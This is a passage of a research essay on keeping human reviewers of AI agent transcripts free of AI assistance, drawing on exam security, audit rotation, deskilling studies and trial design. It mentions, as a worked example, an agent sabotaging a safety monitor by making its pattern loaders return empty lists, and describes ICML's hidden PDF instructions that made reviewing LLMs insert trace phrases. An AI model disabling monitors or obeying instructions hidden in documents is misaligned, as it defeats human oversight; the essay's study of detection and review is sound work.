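All five layers obstruct consultation, the most obvious of the four routes by which AI can shape a verdict. The managed device and the allow-list also block suggestions the reviewer didn't request, such as an AI answer above a page of search results. None of the layers changes how the organisation chose the transcripts or how a year of AI assistance has affected the reviewer's habits.

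Software controls and room controls depend on each other. A reviewer at home with a managed laptop can photograph the screen and show the picture to a chatbot within a minute. In a supervised room with an ordinary laptop, she could use the assistant built into her browser, and a supervisor at the front would see only someone reading.

### Why two examining bodies restricted exams at home

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) has more than 500,000 students. According to ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*, it moved its session exams into centres from March 2026 in every country that has a centre. It had stopped selling remote places for its on-demand exams in those countries in November 2025. Students can still sit remotely if their country has no centre, if they are taking the sustainability diploma, or if they bought an on-demand place before sales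 stopped. Students with disabilities get adjustments inside the centres.

ACCA's stated reason is concern about the "ongoing security" of remote exams as technology evolves, and it does not mention AI. But its chief executive, Helen Brand, told the Financial Times that technology, led by AI tools, had pushed cheating to a "tipping point", as City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* reports. She also said that very few high-stakes exams still allowed remote supervision.

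The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) has required most candidates for the American law-school admissions test (LSAT) to take it at a test centre since August 2026. Susan Krinsky, an LSAC executive vice president, announced the change in February in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*. Her main reason was the security and integrity of the test and, like ACCA, she did not name AI. She also expected fewer technical problems in centres, but warned that testing there was "not a panacea". In May she set out the exceptions in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*. Candidates may apply to test remotely if they need a medical accommodation that a centre can't provide, or if they live more than 180 miles or three hours' travel from one. A person watches remote candidates live, under tighter security than before.

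Krinsky reports that remote candidates were about 40% of the total but accounted for most of the score holds, in which LSAC delays a result to protect the test's integrity. A remote candidate was therefore more than one and a half times as likely to have a score held as a candidate in a centre. This doesn't show that remote candidates cheated more by the same factor, because candidates had chosen where to sit and remote sessions may raise more false alarms.

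Besides software, ACCA's remote exams had invigilators and LSAC had people watching in real time, yet both organisations decided that this was not secure enough. A locked laptop with nobody watching is even less secure, so it probably won't stop anyone determined to use a chatbot. The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams* repeats a student's account of a friend who photographed exam questions and gave them to a chatbot. The story is third-hand, but the method takes no technical skill, and no lock on the exam computer can prevent it.

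These decisions are only indirect evidence about alignment review. Neither body's statement gives a cheating rate from before or after the change. Exam candidates have much more to gain from cheating than salaried reviewers do, and examining bodies also worry about impostors and stolen questions. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the LSAT decision to cheating in mainland China, so chatbots may have had little to do with it.

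In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tested requests and software controls on paid online workers outside a supervised room. Directly asking workers not to use a language model and making the text harder to copy cut estimated use from 27.6% to about 16%. Of 31 workers whose behaviour revealed that they had used a model, for example by finishing impossibly fast, only 11 admitted using one.

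*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), a later study of 250 survey respondents, found that the recruitment platform affected suspected AI use far more than survey length or a request not to use AI. Suspected use ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. On Mechanical Turk, disabling copy and paste led to worse answers. On Prolific, none of the 50 people asked to avoid AI appeared to use it, but so few of those not asked did that chance could explain the difference. Copying and pasting was also one of the better signs of AI use, so an organisation that disables it loses a way to detect that use. It could instead let reviewers copy text within the review software, so that they can quote transcripts, and record any attempt to paste from outside.

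### Eight weeks behind a firewall

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) combined software locks with a supervised workplace in their trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to have access to either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Participants worked in the laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, in the summer of 2025.

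The 76 people in the internet arm used laptops and smartphones issued by the researchers. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked all known language-model tools, including the AI overviews in search engines. Participants could read online forums but not post, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an outsider for help. The two arms worked in separate spaces, which made it harder to see a chatbot on someone else's screen. Monitoring software recorded the applications and websites participants used.

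This was a block-list, which allows any site not on it, so a small or new chatbot could have been reachable until somebody noticed it. Omissions from an allow-list are safer, since a reviewer who needs an unlisted site has to ask for it.

Hong and colleagues checked whether people had kept to the internet arm's rules with a questionnaire at the end of the study, or when someone left early:

| Use of an AI tool during the study | People in the internet arm |
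|---|---|
| Never | 65 |
| Once | 2 |
| Occasionally, in up to a quarter of sessions | 2 |
| Often | 0 |
| No answer recorded | 7 |

Four of the 69 people who answered, or about 6%, admitted using AI, and excluding them changed none of the trial's conclusions. The rate is far below the 22.5% of reviewers who admitted breaking ICML's ban, so the controls may well have helped. But the groups differ in other ways, and both figures depend on people answering honestly. If participants were as reluctant to confess as the workers whom Veselovsky and colleagues caught, about 11 of them, or 16%, would have used AI. Counting all seven people who didn't answer as AI users gives 14%.

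The questionnaire covered use "during the study", so the answers can't show whether anyone bypassed the firewall or used a chatbot at home. Hong and colleagues had forbidden participants to study the tasks outside sessions, and the internet arm to use language models for help, but they don't describe any technical check on either rule or mention collecting personal phones. Their formal measure of adherence counted attendance and use of the assigned tools, so a person in the internet arm who consulted a chatbot every evening could still have met it.

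People seem to have tolerated the restrictions quite well. Sixty-four people in each arm attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, and the two arms reported similar frustration and effort. METR had much more trouble with developers who refused to work without AI. The difference is probably partly due to selection, since Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who refused randomisation, paid by the hour with a bonus for completing the study, and recruited novices who had no established way of doing this work with AI. Even so, the internet arm's belief that language models would have helped them grew between the second week and the eighth, while belief in the models' usefulness fell among people who had them.

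Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, relied more on instructions. They told participants in the condition without AI to use Google's "Web" tab, which omits AI overviews. Their platform logged every call to a language model, but they concede that participants could have used one elsewhere. They consider this unlikely for the written tasks, because most of those participants were staff working in person for hourly pay, without bonuses for good answers. The argument about pay is reasonable, but METR's developers were also paid hourly and still avoided tasks that they might have to do by hand. People also use AI to avoid tedious work, and reading transcripts can be very tedious.

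### What an allow-list for alignment review would admit

An examination board can remove almost everything from a candidate's computer, but an alignment reviewer needs to search for information, run code and read transcripts that may be as long as a book. The ordinary tools for all three tasks now contain AI.

| Task | Where AI gets in | What the organisation could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a transcript | Summaries, highlights, search by meaning | A plain text viewer with exact-word search |
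| Reading and changing code | Suggestions and explanations in the editor | An editor without those features, plus error checkers that apply fixed rules |
| Running code | Models stored on the machine, or code that calls a model elsewhere | A machine with no outside connection and an approved set of software packages |
| Looking things up | Generated answers and AI-written pages | Saved manuals and papers, with limited web search |
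| Writing the verdict | Grammar tools that rewrite sentences | A plain form |

Web search is the hardest to settle, because a search engine can display an AI answer that influences the reviewer whether or not she wanted it. ICML's ban exempts inadvertent AI use in web search and in spelling or grammar checkers. That is sensible as a rule about misconduct, since a reviewer shouldn't be punished for what a search engine displayed, but it doesn't prevent the influence.

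Suppose a reviewer is reading the transcript in which an agent made a monitor's pattern-loading functions return empty lists. She searches for why such a function might return an empty list, and reads in an AI-generated paragraph above the results that this is a common way to stop a service from crashing. She has followed ICML's rule, but an AI has still given her an innocent explanation for the sabotage she is supposed to judge.

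An allow-list could therefore be based on what a tool produces, regardless of the reviewer's intent. A spelling checker can correct "recieve" without affecting the verdict on a transcript, but a grammar tool that changes "this may be sabotage" to "this is sabotage" alters it. A search engine that uses a language model to rank its results is a borderline case. The ranking affects which pages the reviewer reads, but if the search engine displays no generated text, it doesn't give her an assessment of the item. Allowing the ranking and blocking generated answers seems a fair compromise, if the organisation discloses it.

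Live search causes another problem for seeded items. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found some of the test questions posted in full online. If an organisation bases a seeded item on a published incident, a reviewer with a search engine might find the answer without noticing the flaw in the transcript. A saved library of manuals and papers avoids this problem and most AI-generated answers, but someone has to keep it up to date.

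When a review involves code, the organisation has to control which software and data files the reviewer can load, because a small language model already on the machine can run without a network connection. Alignment research also often uses one model to grade another's answers, and a reviewer who reruns such an experiment would be getting new verdicts from an AI. She can instead check the stored grades, for example by grading fifty of the answers herself and seeing how often she agrees. The original grades are part of the research under review, so her review still counts as unassisted.

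A software update can also add AI features to an approved tool. The organisation should keep the same versions throughout a round of reviews and retest each tool before updating it. Browsers need particular care because some can now run an AI agent that reads pages and fills in forms. Xu and Malkin tried agents from three providers on their survey and found that the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer. This is encouraging, but an organisation shouldn't rely on it.

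### When AI has chosen the file in the room

Even perfect control of the review room is of limited use if an AI tool selected the material reviewed there. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain sabotage. An AI tool gives high scores to 60 of those 100 and low scores to the other 40. A reviewer in a sealed room then reads the 200 transcripts with the highest scores. However good she is, she can find at most 60 cases of sabotage, because she never sees the 40 that the tool scored low.

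A summary causes a similar problem within a single transcript. A reviewer who reads that the agent repaired a service may never open the part of the log where the agent disabled it. Highlighting, AI-written titles and sorting by suspicion also convey the tool's assessment, but less obviously.

The remedy is to draw raw transcripts at random:

1. The organisation makes a numbered list of every transcript from the period, before any AI tool filters or scores them.
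2. It fixes the list, for example by sending a hash of it to an outsider.
3. It uses a random number that it can't control to select the items.
4. The reviewer gets the original logs in random order, without scores, summaries or highlights.

The third step prevents the organisation from repeating the draw until it gets a harmless-looking sample. Hong and colleagues solved the same problem when they assigned people to study arms. They used random numbers from a public service run by NIST, the American standards institute, and registered in advance the times of the numbers they would use, so that an outsider could check the assignment. An alignment team could pick its transcripts in the same way.

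If 100 of 100,000 transcripts are bad, a reviewer who reads 200 at random has only an 18% chance of seeing a bad one, so finding none is little evidence that rare flaws are absent. When none of n random items has a flaw, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 200 items that limit is 1.5%, or 1,500 bad transcripts in the pool. If she notices only half of the flaws she reads, the limit doubles to 3%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 transcripts, or 300 hours at six minutes each, even if she misses nothing.

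Random sampling is good at finding common problems that the AI tool misses. Suppose that 2% of transcripts contain a form of deception that the tool consistently scores as harmless. The 200 highest-scoring transcripts might include none of these, but a random 200 would include four on average and have a 98% chance of including at least one. Reviewers should therefore spend part of the locked-down time on random transcripts. They can spend the rest on high-scoring ones, which are better for finding known forms of sabotage. The organisation should mix the two kinds and not tell reviewers which is which, because knowing that a transcript scored high would reveal the AI's assessment. It should also report the results for the two kinds separately.

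A reviewer reading 250 words a minute needs nearly seven hours to read a 100,000-word transcript. Instead of an AI summary, she can use an ordinary program to list every command the agent ran and every file it changed, without filtering them by importance. She can start from that list and look up the surrounding text herself. Reading a random extract would be quicker, but she could easily miss the sabotage or see an action without the instruction that explains it.

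### The price of the room, and the hours outside it

The staff time per transcript depends mostly on where the reviewers are. Suppose ten of them already work in the same building, and one person supervises a four-hour session. At six minutes a transcript they read 400, and the session takes 44 hours of staff time, or 6.6 minutes a transcript. Now suppose a single specialist travels three hours each way for a session of the same length and has a supervisor to herself. She reads 40 transcripts, and the session takes 14 hours of staff time, or 21 minutes a transcript. These figures leave out laptops, fares and the technician who maintains the allow-list. The specialist would also probably work more slowly than this when she has to check code without her usual tools.

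However, better compliance makes a trial of AI assistance smaller. In the earlier example, a trial with secret AI use in 22.5% of the unassisted reviews needed 501 seeded flaws in each arm. If controls cut secret use to 6%, the rate that participants admitted to Hong and colleagues, the trial would need about 330 in each arm. That would save roughly 340 readings across both arms, or 34 hours. Supervising the 330 unassisted readings in groups of ten would take little more than three hours. For a team that already shares an office, using a supervised room would probably save more time than it takes, even if the true rate of secret use is somewhat higher than 6%.

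Lost expertise is harder to make up for. Some specialists live far away, some won't accept the conditions, and some need assistive software that the allow-list excludes. A reviewer may also need to ask a colleague about an unfamiliar system. If the colleague has read an AI summary of the same transcript, their answer can pass the AI's opinion on to the reviewer. One solution is to keep a few experts on call who haven't seen the items, and to record their answers.

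A locked-down session guarantees that reviewers work without AI only while it lasts. A reviewer who works on the project may have read AI summaries of the same transcripts that morning, or discussed the suspicious code with a chatbot the week before. Hong and colleagues controlled their participants' tools for 20 of the 168 hours each week and relied on rules for the rest. A laboratory can do a little better by choosing reviewers from outside the project, revealing the items only when the session starts, and asking reviewers what they have already read about the items. These steps don't remove general ideas that reviewers have absorbed from AI tools, such as the belief that empty lists are usually harmless.

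When a review takes several days, the reviewer can go home each evening and describe the problem to a chatbot from memory. Where possible, the organisation should divide the work into pieces that fit into one session and have her record a verdict on each before she leaves. That works for transcripts, but less well for a safety report whose argument has to be judged as a whole. For such a report, she can record a provisional verdict at the end of each day, so that a sudden change overnight is at least visible.

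Not every unassisted review needs all five layers. If the only person who understands a piece of training code lives a day's journey away, the laboratory can send that person a managed laptop, watch the session by video, and record the review as unassisted under weaker controls. This is better than having a generalist who can't follow the code review it in a sealed room.

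## Rotating reviewers: auditors, pilots and endoscopists

A locked room controls which tools a reviewer can use during a session, but it can't reverse how a year of AI assistance has changed the way she searches transcripts. So an organisation also has to consider who does its unassisted reviews. The obvious remedy is to rotate reviewers, but "rotation" can mean three practices that address different problems.

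Reassignment changes who reviews a particular team or model. A reviewer who has passed a team's work for four years may have come to trust its members and may be reluctant to find a flaw she missed last time. Under unassisted duty, every reviewer takes a turn working without AI, say one week in five. This keeps everyone in practice and shares out the slower work. A never-assisted pool is a group of reviewers who work without AI for months or years. Their results show how well people review when they have no AI habits, which can't be learned from reviewers who stop using AI for only a week.

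A laboratory that confuses these practices may adopt one and expect the benefits of another. For example, if it moves reviewers between teams every year, each new reviewer may use the same AI assistant as the last.

### Changing the auditor

Financial auditors have had to rotate for more than twenty years. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the partner who leads a public company's audit, and the partner who reviews it, to rotate at least every five years, though the company can keep the same audit firm (Lennox 2014, *Auditor tenure and rotation*). The Act also called for a study of requiring companies to change firms, and the General Accounting Office concluded in 2003 that this might not be the most efficient remedy. Since 2016, the European Union has required listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms, normally after ten years, though member states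 can allow longer.

Evidence that a new partner helps comes from China, where partners also rotate every five years. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) uses reports that Chinese audit firms must make to the Ministry of Finance. These give each public company's earnings before the audit, so researchers can see whether the auditor made the company correct them. The sample covered 6,341 company-years from 2006 to 2010, according to an article of the same title by CUHK Business School, where Zhang works. Partners were more likely to demand a correction in their last year before compulsory rotation, as were their successors in their first year. The likely explanation is that departing partners tidy up because a colleague is about to see their work, and that new partners notice things their predecessors had stopped noticing.

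American data show much less benefit. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) used a regulator's confidential records, which according to CPA Practice Advisor covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 compulsory rotations between 2008 and 2014. They found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner improved them. After a rotation, audit hours rose and fees fell, so the audit firms seem to have paid for the new partner's learning. Both changes reversed over the partner's term.

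The two results may be compatible. Gipper and colleagues found signs of "shadowing", where the next partner follows an audit before taking it over. This makes the handover smoother, but a successor who has spent months watching her predecessor's audit no longer sees it with fresh eyes. The studies also measured quality differently. The Chinese corrections include only errors that auditors caught, and nobody knows how many they missed.

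Changing the whole firm doesn't seem clearly better. In an earlier version of their paper, Gipper and colleagues found that changes of firm were more disruptive than compulsory changes of partner and more likely to affect audit quality. In *How Do Various Forms of Auditor Rotation Affect Audit Quality?*, Firth, Rui and Wu (2012) looked at how often Chinese auditors qualified or otherwise modified their opinion of a company's accounts. Compulsory changes of firm had no effect on how often they did so, and compulsory changes of partner had an effect only in less developed regions.

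New auditors also need time to learn about the client. Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, found signs of difficulty in the first year after a change of partner at the four largest firms, and for at least three years at other firms. The difficulties also appeared greater in small offices and for auditors who didn't specialise in the client's industry. Most alignment teams are more like small offices. If a new model comes out every few months, a reviewer who needs a year to understand a lab's training code may never catch up.

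A laboratory can reduce this loss without passing on the departing reviewer's opinions. She can explain how the logs work, what each training environment is for and where the files are. Her past verdicts should stay hidden from her successor and the successor's AI tools until the successor has recorded a first judgment.

But reassigning a review does not remove the assistant's blind spots if both reviewers use the same assistant. The closest equivalent to changing audit firms would be bringing in an outside evaluator that uses a different developer's model or no model.

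The team under review should also have no say in which reviewers return or when. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* studied the return of audit partners in China, where a partner may resume an audit after two years away. Clients that had larger corrections just before the two years ended were more likely to get their old partner back, and returning partners tended to treat them more favourably.

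### What pilots forget

Airline pilots rarely fly by hand but must be able to do so when the automation fails, which is the problem that unassisted duty is supposed to solve. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to give pilots opportunities to practise manual flying, for example when their workload is low.

Practice helps only if it covers the skills that fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even if they had practised little. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures.

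Alignment reviewers might lose similar skills. A reviewer who has spent a year reading passages that an AI highlighted can probably still recognise sabotage when someone shows it to her, but she may have become worse at following an agent's actions across a long log or noticing that an expected test is missing. An organisation that wants to measure this should give her whole transcripts that contain a flaw. Short extracts would mostly test recognition, so she could do well on them even if she had lost the ability to search.

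The aviation advice to practise when workload is low is sensible for safety, but following it would bias measurements of unassisted performance. If reviewers work unassisted only in quiet weeks, they will have more time than usual for each item, and perhaps easier items. An organisation can hold practice sessions whenever it likes, but it should randomly select the weeks and items it uses for measurement.

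### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence that AI assistance weakens unassisted work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The usual measure of performance is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares this rate at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen. After the introduction, the tool was on or off depending on the date.

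| Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| Afterwards, AI off | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| Afterwards, AI on | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had been in practice for almost 28 years on average, and only four of them improved. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when an AI tool was on.

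However, the study was observational and no group of doctors went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed around the end of 2021 could have caused some of the fall. For example, Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that busier doctors might have found fewer growths because they were tired or short of time. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits.

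The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

The last row of the table is also a reason for caution. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas less often than before they had it, though this difference could be due to chance. If the AI helps while it is on, they should have exceeded their earlier rate, unless their loss of skill carried over into assisted work or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The study can't distinguish these explanations. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe it as a way of generating hypotheses, which seems right.

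Later studies haven't confirmed the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. It measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
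|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first, but the uncertainty is wide. For the experienced doctors, the lower end of the reported interval corresponds to a final rate of about 23%, a fall of five percentage points, so the trial can't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. In the inexperienced group, three doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

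*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), covers three years at a single centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. According to an author commentary on the study, it included 53 doctors and 4,712 examinations. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates kept improving. But people usually improve over three years anyway, and that can hide a loss from using AI. If a doctor would have gained five points without AI but gained only two with it, her record would still show an improvement. The same problem affects the inexperienced Norwegians, whose last phase came about a year and a half after their first.

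On this evidence, nobody can say with confidence that AI assistance weakens unassisted detection, even in the specialty that has studied it most closely. But the studies are useful for planning unassisted duty because they tested two different schedules. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI and did 47% of their later examinations without it. If the fall in their detection rate was real, even that much practice didn't prevent it. The Norwegians' final phase came after AI had been completely removed, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

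An unassisted week may therefore be better than unassisted afternoons, and the first day or two may work best as a warm-up, though this is only a guess. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduling practice with the AI off and recording performance with and without it separately. An organisation that keeps such records can check whether reviewers catch more seeded flaws on Friday than on Monday. If they do, it should lengthen the unassisted turns, although reviewers who dislike working without AI may resist.

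### Four effects of getting used to AI

The colonoscopy studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) set out four comparisons that a trial could make, given that a person's decision may depend both on whether she has AI now and on whether she had it before. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance in their review dealt with this.

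Let Y be the share of flaws that reviewers catch at a given time, with their history of AI assistance in brackets. Each 1 is an assisted decision and each 0 an unassisted one, and the last digit is the current decision. So Y(1…1, 0) is the share caught by reviewers who had AI for every earlier decision but not for this one. The figures in the last column are invented.

| Effect | Definition | Example |
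|---|---|---|
| Global | Y(1…1, 1) − Y(0…0, 0) | 78% − 80% = −2 points |
| Immediate | Y(0…0, 1) − Y(0…0, 0) | 84% − 80% = +4 points |
| Habituation | Y(1…1, 1) − Y(0…0, 1) | 78% − 84% = −6 points |
| Skilling | Y(1…1, 0) − Y(0…0, 0) | 70% − 80% = −10 points |

The global effect is what an organisation gains or loses by using AI on everything instead of nothing. It is the sum of the immediate effect, which is what AI does for someone using it for the first time, and the habituation effect, which is what repeated use adds or takes away.

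In the example, AI helps at first and then does harm as people get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi say this may be because people start to accept whatever the AI suggests, or because they get tired of its suggestions and ignore even the good ones. Which has happened can't be determined from the numbers alone, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing people as well. They propose extra training, or showing the AI's suggestion only where it is most likely to help. If the AI did harm at first and helped later, practice sessions before the tool goes into real use would make more sense.

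The skilling effect matters most for an unassisted share. In the example, reviewers who have never had AI catch 80% of flaws, and reviewers who are used to it catch 70% when they work alone. An organisation that staffs its unassisted arm with the second group will understate what the first group would find by 10 points. It will also misjudge its AI tool. Habituated reviewers catch 78% with AI and 70% without, so the tool appears to add eight points, when the organisation would in fact catch two points more if nobody had ever used it. In general:

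apparent benefit = global effect − skilling effect

Here that is −2 − (−10) = +8. A negative skilling effect makes the AI look better because it lowers the performance of people working without the AI.

Budzyń and colleagues warn that this may have happened in randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy, where doctors in the unassisted arm often used AI on other patients. Taken at face value, Budzyń and colleagues' own figures give a skilling effect of −6.0 points, a global effect of 25.3 − 28.4 = −3.1 points and an apparent benefit of 25.3 − 22.4 = +2.9 points. A trial that began after the AI arrived would have found that it helped, while a comparison with the earlier period suggests that it did harm. The earlier period had different patients and a lighter workload, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion.

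### A trial in which people start and stop

To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design. It randomly assigns people to have AI always, never, from a certain period onwards, or until a certain period. With four periods there are eight schedules:

| Schedule | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Never | none | none | none | none |
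| Start in period 2 | none | AI | AI | AI |
| Start in period 3 | none | none | AI | AI |
| Start in period 4 | none | none | none | AI |
| Stop in period 2 | AI | none | none | none |
| Stop in period 3 | AI | AI | none | none |
| Stop in period 4 | AI | AI | AI | none |

In period 3, the skilling effect is the difference between people who have just stopped using AI and those who have had none so far, namely the "never" group and the people due to start in period 4. The immediate effect is the difference between people who have just started and this same comparison group. The habituation effect is the difference between people who have had AI in all three periods and those who have just started. Both groups in each comparison work in the same period, so a change in workload or in the type of item affects both, a protection the Polish study lacked.

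Randomising items within each reviewer, as NeurIPS does, is simpler. Wang and Baiocchi show that it generally gives a biased estimate of the global effect if earlier exposure changes later decisions. One of their models is of automation bias, in which a person agrees with the AI more often as her recent exposure to it grows:

chance of agreeing = starting rate + immediate increase + b × recent exposure

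Recent exposure is a running average of her past assignments, from 0 (no AI) to 1 (AI on everything), and b measures how strongly exposure affects her. Her exposure settles around 0.5 in a trial that gives her AI on a random half of the items, and rises towards 1 once the organisation gives her AI on everything. With b = 0.2, exposure adds 10 percentage points to her agreement in the trial and 20 in real use, so the trial shows only half of the growth in automation bias.

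This is a serious objection to the cheapest trial for a small alignment team. The team gets a more precise answer, but to the slightly different question of how much AI helps people who use it about half the time. That may be good enough for choosing between two tools, but it can't show what the same people would find if they had never used either.

The double wedge also depends on assumptions that alignment review could easily break. One reviewer's use of AI must not affect another's decisions, so reviewers on different schedules shouldn't discuss the items. The AI has to stay the same throughout the trial, which is hard when laboratories replace their models every few months. Wang and Baiocchi developed the method for yes-or-no decisions and tools that recommend a single answer. They acknowledge that many language models don't fit this description, but they expect the same ideas about changing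 behaviour to apply.

### How many reviewers it takes

A trial with four periods needs at least eight people, one for each schedule, but eight is far too few to learn anything. Wang and Baiocchi derive how many people to put on each schedule to keep the worst-case error small, and suggest that researchers with few people consider assigning each person to use AI always or never. That simpler design can estimate the global effect but not the skilling effect.

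A team that mainly wants to measure the skilling effect needs only two of the schedules. It randomly assigns people either never to use AI or to use it until the last period, when everyone reviews seeded items without it. This compares different people, so it needs many of them. Suppose the true catch rates are 80% and 70%, each person reads 58 seeded flaws, and the intraclass correlation within a person's results is 0.1. The team then needs 34 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Adding more flaws would hardly help, because even with thousands per person, each group would need about 30 people.

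Testing everyone before the trial as well would help much more. The team could then compare how much each person has changed, which cancels out initial differences in skill. If nothing but AI use alters how good people are relative to one another, about nine in each group would be enough. That is optimistic, but several laboratories could together recruit 18 reviewers. They would need two sets of seeded flaws so that nobody sees the same flaw twice. Half of the reviewers would get each set first, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets doesn't bias the result.

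### Finding people without AI habits

All of this assumes that the "never" group has no AI habits, but a trial controls only what happens after it starts. If every reviewer at a laboratory has used AI for two years, those assigned to "never" have only recently stopped using a tool they were used to. The trial might then find a skilling effect close to zero because both groups had already lost the same skill, and the laboratory would wrongly conclude that AI had done no damage.

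Reviewers who have never used AI are getting harder to find. More than nine in ten ICML reviewers who were allowed to use a language model said they had, and the graduates who will become alignment reviewers have probably used chatbots throughout their studies. "Never assisted" will therefore need a narrower meaning, such as never having had AI help in judging a transcript. The organisation should record what each member of the pool has used AI for, and how recently, to see whether lighter users do better on seeded items. It shouldn't conclude from such a difference that AI use affects skill, since people who avoid AI may differ in other ways.

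Recruiting people who object to AI would fill the pool quickly but make this problem worse. It is better to hire reviewers first and then choose at random who joins, and to state these terms in the job offer. The restriction can be limited to AI help with review. Members still need to read many agent transcripts and learn how agents behave to be able to follow the material.

A pool of never-assisted reviewers also shrinks. If a laboratory starts with six and a quarter of those remaining leave or start using AI each year, it will have two or three after three years. Each replacement has to learn the job without the tools everyone else learns with, and may learn more slowly as a result. AI might even make new reviewers better at working alone. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors ended with a higher detection rate than they started with, though the difference could easily be chance. A laboratory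 should therefore test both groups without AI rather than assume that its never-assisted reviewers are its best unassisted ones.

In a small team, keeping a never-assisted pool also makes it harder to reassign reviewers. Suppose six people can understand a laboratory's training code, and each new model needs two of them. If everyone is interchangeable, each person can sit out two models before returning. But suppose two of the six have never used AI for review, and each model needs one of them alongside an assisted colleague. Those two have to alternate, so each sits out only one model at a time, while the other four can each sit out three.

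Pooling reviewers with an outside evaluator would ease this, if the laboratory is willing to show its code to the evaluator's reviewers. Otherwise it has to choose, and for most small teams I'd keep the never-assisted reviewers and accept that they return sooner. The evidence that a fresh reviewer finds more is mixed. The laboratory can also bring in a new assisted reviewer at any time, but it may not be able to replace its last never-assisted reviewer once that person starts using AI.

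## Checking whether reviewers complied: hidden instructions, detectors, logs and surveys

A laboratory can't maintain a never-assisted pool, or honestly report an unassisted share, unless it can check whether its reviewers are using AI. In 2026, ICML hid instructions for language models in the papers it sent to reviewers and caught 506 people who had agreed not to use them. In an anonymous survey after the review process ended, a much larger share of reviewers admitted using them, but neither figure is the true rate.

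### How ICML caught 506 reviewers

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how the check worked:

1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two of the phrases at random.
3. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF that an LLM would read but a person normally wouldn't see. It told the LLM to include both phrases in any review it wrote.
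4. They searched the submitted reviews for the phrases.
5. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

The organisers confirmed violations in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under the conservative policy, which banned LLMs. All 506 had either asked for the ban or said they would accept it. The organisers deleted the 795 reviews. They also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because each had broken the ban in more than half of their reviews.

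Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, who had to review because they had submitted papers of their own. ICML rejected 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 reviewers had no such papers to reject, so the penalty for the same violation varied greatly. The rejections also penalized co-authors who may have known nothing about the review.

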